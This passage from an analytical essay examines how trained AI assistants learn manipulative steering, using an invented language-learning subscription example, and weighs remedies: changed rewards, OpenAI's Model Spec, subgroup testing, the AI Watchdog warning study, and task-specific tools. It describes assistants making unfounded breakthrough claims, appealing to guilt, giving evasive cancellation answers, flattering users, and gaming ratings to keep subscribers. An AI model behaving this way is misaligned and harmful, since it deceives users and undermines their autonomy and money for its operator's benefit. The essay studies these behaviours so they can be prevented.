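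Whether blame is fair matters most when a court decides on a punishment. A court can order the shop to correct its assistant and compensate customers without finding that anyone behaved badly, and can reserve heavy fines for companies that knew what their assistants were doing or should have checked. Compensation is not a punishment, because it returns money that customers would otherwise have asked for. Intent can still matter as evidence. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that American courts treat proof of intent as important even under deceptive-trade laws that do not require it.

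Recklessness falls between intending a tactic and knowing nothing about it. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need not mean to manipulate, as long as he intends some aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. A company that rewards an assistant for keeping refunds low and never reads what the assistant tells customers is arguably reckless in this sense. A company that tested the assistant carefully but missed a subtle tactic is not, even though its customers lost the same amount of money.

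## Proposals for keeping a learned assistant from steering

Laws on manipulative design mostly forbid a result and leave companies to work out how to avoid it. A designer who writes every screen can avoid steering users by leaving out manipulative tactics.

This method fails when training finds the tactics. Suppose a language-learning service costs $12 a month and has an assistant that teaches, marks exercises and answers questions about the account. The company trains the assistant to keep subscribers, so a conversation earns a reward if the learner is still paying 30 days later. Good teaching raises the reward, but so do some less honest replies to a learner who mentions leaving. The figures here are invented:

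| Reply to a learner who mentions leaving | Learners who stay, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Explains how to cancel | 40 |
| Explains how to cancel and offers a lighter lesson plan | 44 |
| Gives a vague answer about how to cancel | 50 |
| Says that it will miss her | 52 |
| Claims, without grounds, that she is close to a breakthrough | 55 |

Nobody at the company wrote these replies, so nobody could decide to leave one out. Training reinforces the claim about a breakthrough. If staff notice and penalise that claim, training reinforces the appeal to guilt instead, and then the vague answer. The lighter lesson plan is reinforced only after staff have found and penalised every reply that scores above it, and there may be many, because a language model can write far more than five replies. Williams and colleagues ran into this problem when they filtered out lies about bookings and their model began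 talking users out of booking.

Other proposals are to change the reward, give the model written rules, test it before release, warn users while they talk to it, or build something other than a conversational assistant.

### Changing what training rewards

The company could stop training the assistant on renewals, votes and time spent, and instead pay language teachers to grade its answers. The assistant would then get no extra reward for an unfounded claim about a breakthrough, provided the teachers recognised it as unfounded.

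The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, models that had shown little harmful behaviour learned it from training on simulated approval, so a company that skips such training should avoid much of the harm. Some harm would remain, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and teachers who like an encouraging tone might reward flattery themselves.

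The incentive to win renewals can also return if the company trains several versions on the teachers' grades and releases the one with the most renewals. Krueger and colleagues found that selection can restore an incentive that training left out. The company could instead choose the version with the best grades and use renewals only to prompt an investigation if they fall sharply, though few subscription businesses would find that easy.

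Another remedy is to keep using users' opinions but collect them later, when users know how things turned out. OpenAI gave some support to this idea when it blamed the problems with its April 2025 update on too much attention to short-term feedback. Suppose the language service asks everyone still subscribed after three months to rate it out of 10. The 44 learners who would have stayed given an honest offer rate it 8, and the 11 who stayed only because of the false claim rate it 3.

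Average after the honest reply = 8.0

Average after the false claim = (44 × 8 + 11 × 3) / 55 = 7.0

A reward based on the average favours the honest reply, but one based on the total does not, because the 11 unhappy learners raise the total from 352 points to 385. However, the assistant can raise the average by encouraging lukewarm learners to leave.

Later ratings can also be gamed. If the assistant keeps telling the 11 learners how well they are doing, and they come to rate the service 9, the average after the false claim rises to 8.2 and the false claim again scores higher. Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting preferences addresses this kind of change, but it requires a forecast of what each person would have wanted otherwise. Late ratings are also slow and coarse. One number after three months covers hundreds of replies, so it is hard to determine during training which of them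 deserved the credit.

The language service can reward the assistant for its learners' marks in an independent exam. Praise does not raise those marks. Many businesses lack this option, and a companion app or a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

### Rules written for the model

A developer can also write a document describing how its model should behave, then train and test the model against it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is one such document. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI commits to not letting people use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. A rule headed "No other objectives" forbids models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. Users and outside companies cannot override this rule.

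In one example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money, and she needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. In the approved answer, the model compares the plans and tells her that the free one may still serve her well. It is forbidden to tell her that she should definitely upgrade. OpenAI adds that the model should "avoid steering users toward paid options" unless this clearly fits the user's own goals and circumstances. Unlike the older guidelines for designers, this rule directly addresses the employer's interest.

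In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the same rule as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October text of the rule does not mention time. Somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial, and a company that gains from longer visits is not a neutral judge. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern topics such as teenagers and false premises, and do not mention revenue or engagement.

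The rule on revenue protects users from OpenAI's commercial interests, but not from those of the companies that build on its models. If the language service used an OpenAI model, the service's instructions would take priority over the learner's. In another of the document's examples, a shop tells the model not to bring up competitors and to steer customers who ask about them towards its own products, and the approved answer follows these instructions. OpenAI allows this because it trusts that companies which restrict their users too much will lose business. Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment gives little support for that trust, because their mild dark pattern caused so little backlash.

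The service could therefore instruct its assistant to mention the benefits of staying. Inventing a breakthrough would be harder to defend, because the assistant is truthful by default and only an explicit instruction can override that.

OpenAI has tested its own models' compliance with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. The compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested.

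The improvement is probably real, but these figures are weak evidence about steering. They include no separate score for manipulation or engagement, and they rest on fewer than three conversations per clause. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday situations, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they did not weight the prompts by importance or frequency. Part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer rules, and the model that did the grading also got the highest score.

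OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the rules. Training can lag behind a revision, cannot cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations. It can also teach behaviour that contradicts the rules, as it did in the April 2025 update. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug. Compliance with the *Model Spec* is only one of the things OpenAI considers when it sets its reward signals, so other considerations can outweigh a written rule.

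A rule against false encouragement would give the language service's staff a standard for calling the breakthrough claim a fault. But if renewals stayed in the reward, training would favour replies that follow the rule and still keep people paying. One such reply might be "Many learners find that the next month is the most rewarding."

### Testing before release, group by group

A company that cannot predict which steering tactics a model will learn in training can test the finished model for them. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's personality or behaviour, based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. This addresses the mistake it made in April, but volunteers may not resemble the people a model is most likely to mislead.

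An average over all users can hide a tactic aimed at a few. Suppose the language assistant makes its false claim in 50% of relevant conversations with learners who lack confidence, who are 2% of the total, and in 1% of conversations with everyone else:

average rate = 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2%

If the rate of false claims was 1% for everybody before training, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 false claims after training, up from 10, which chance could plausibly explain. A sample of 100 conversations with unconfident learners would show an obvious increase, from one false claim to about 50.

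A company may struggle to know which groups to examine. In the simulated experiment, a model could tell users apart by something as irrelevant as a favourite colour. If the service stores 200 facts about each learner and tests each fact at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will look suspicious even if the assistant treats everyone alike. A tactic might also depend on a pair of facts, and there are 19,900 pairs. The company can start with groups it has reason to worry about, such as people who are lonely, in debt or new to the service, but it will miss a tactic aimed at learners who write late at night.

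Developers can reduce a problem once they have named and measured it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to recognise people who used it as a main source of emotional support and encourage them to contact other people and professionals. According to OpenAI's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians, replies that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI made this a standard expectation for future models.

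A better test score is weaker evidence of better behavior when a company has trained its model on material that resembles the test. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores of Williams and colleagues' therapy model, but the model still encouraged harmful habits. Tests also help only if someone is willing to act on the results. Amazon's staff measured users' confusion on the Prime pages quite well, but their managers kept the pages.

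### Warning the user during the conversation

A third party can warn users about an assistant without the cooperation of its maker. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads a conversation with a chatbot and alerts the user to possible dark patterns. The program appears as an animated dog beside the chat. The dog barks when a language model separate from the chatbot detects flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to human feelings, an unrequested topic slipped into an answer, or harmful advice. The team includes Pattie Maes, who defended software agents against Shneiderman in 1997.

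The researchers recruited 150 people in the United States and divided them into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation on social media. The researchers had told the chatbot to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 messages, and each of those ten led to a decision. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example. In the last two groups, the dog barked during the conversation and asked about the suspicious message. People in one of these groups could dismiss the question, while those in the other had to answer it in writing. Anyone could flag a message as a dark pattern by clicking an icon.

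| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged the dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect on what they did. The effect was clearest when people chose between two real hotels and the chatbot warmly recommended the one that had lower ratings and cost more. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings. The compulsory answer, which the researchers had expected to work best, did not clearly help, but it was not significantly worse than the dismissable warning either.

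The warnings changed people's decisions without making them noticeably better at identifying dark patterns. Four fifths of participants flagged nothing, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many dark patterns they flagged or thought they had seen. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings more often than any other pattern, at 14%, yet they followed the accompanying suggestion 73% of the time. People who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising a tactic and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

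That fits the 1997 flattery experiment, but the conclusion is tentative. People can notice a tactic without clicking on an icon, and with 30 people per group, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences.

The measure of compliance is also loose. When the chatbot paid a compliment and then made a suggestion, anyone who accepted the suggestion counted as having complied, even if it was a good one. No group received the same suggestions without the dark patterns, so we can't tell how much of the 71.7% was due to steering, or whether the barking just made people warier of everything. The hotel result is stronger because the recommended hotel was worse on both price and ratings, although nobody had to pay for it or stay there.

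False alarms would be a larger problem in everyday use. In the group with dismissable warnings, the program detected about 87% of the planned dark patterns but also raised an alert on about 23% of the other messages. If it performed equally well on a chatbot that used a dark pattern in only 2% of its messages, it would give about 17 correct alerts and more than 220 false ones per 1,000 messages. Users would probably learn to ignore the alerts, since earlier research has found that people grow used to security warnings.

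The program itself also tries to influence the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that its owner could use it to steer people, and that it could collect evidence of who is easiest to steer. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot and less likely to report dark patterns. The researchers therefore want such programs to be independently audited and to run on the user's own device, though their prototype ran on a server.

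The watchdog program would probably flag the language assistant's statement that it would miss a learner, because that is a claim to human feelings. It might well not flag the claim about a breakthrough, since it reads only the conversation and cannot check her progress. A vague answer about cancelling would give it even less to detect, because such an answer misleads by what it leaves out.

### Tools in place of conversation

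*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) questions the decision to build an assistant at all. It argues that a chatbot usually gives a single answer in a confident voice, which hides the alternatives that a page of search results would show. A friendly conversation also makes disputing the answer seem out of place. Chatbots often end by offering a few next steps, so users feel in control although the chatbot chose the options.

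They would like developers to build more systems for particular tasks, with inputs the user sets and outputs she can inspect. She might move a slider, edit a rule or run a simulation instead of typing a request, with language available as an extra. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers. Their proposal is close to the direct manipulation that Shneiderman defended in 1997.

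In training, such tools can learn fewer ways to steer their users. A program that only scores pronunciation cannot generate messages urging a learner to stay or reporting a breakthrough that never happened. If the language service put cancellation on an ordinary page, every subscriber would see the same wording, and a regulator could check it quickly.

But the paper is an argument based on other people's research and includes no experiment comparing how much chatbots and tools steer the same users. The history of dark patterns is also a reason not to expect too much from the change. Amazon made Prime hard to leave without using a chatbot, and recommender systems can learn to change people's tastes without writing to them. The language service could still train its software to choose the reminders and exercises that keep people subscribed, such as easy exercises just before the renewal date.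 Ghosh and colleagues concede that task-specific systems will reproduce existing harms if the same few companies control the computing power, data and labour behind them, so they also call for public investment and stronger rules.

They also suggest a less drastic change, having a chatbot give several answers to questions that have no single correct one. A learner who mentioned leaving would then see, side by side, how to cancel, pause or switch to a lighter plan. That would be better than a plea to stay, but Amazon's cancellation process also offered several options, and the company decided their order and prominence.

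Some users would lose a lot if assistants gave up conversation. A chatbot lets the untrained users whom Maes had in mind ask for what they need without learning new controls. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge benefits for people with certain disabilities, people who struggle with conventional interfaces, and language learners. They object to conversation as the universal interface, not to its use in such cases. A learner practising spoken French needs something that answers her, so the service in this example could move account questions to a plain page but would have to keep conversation for lessons.
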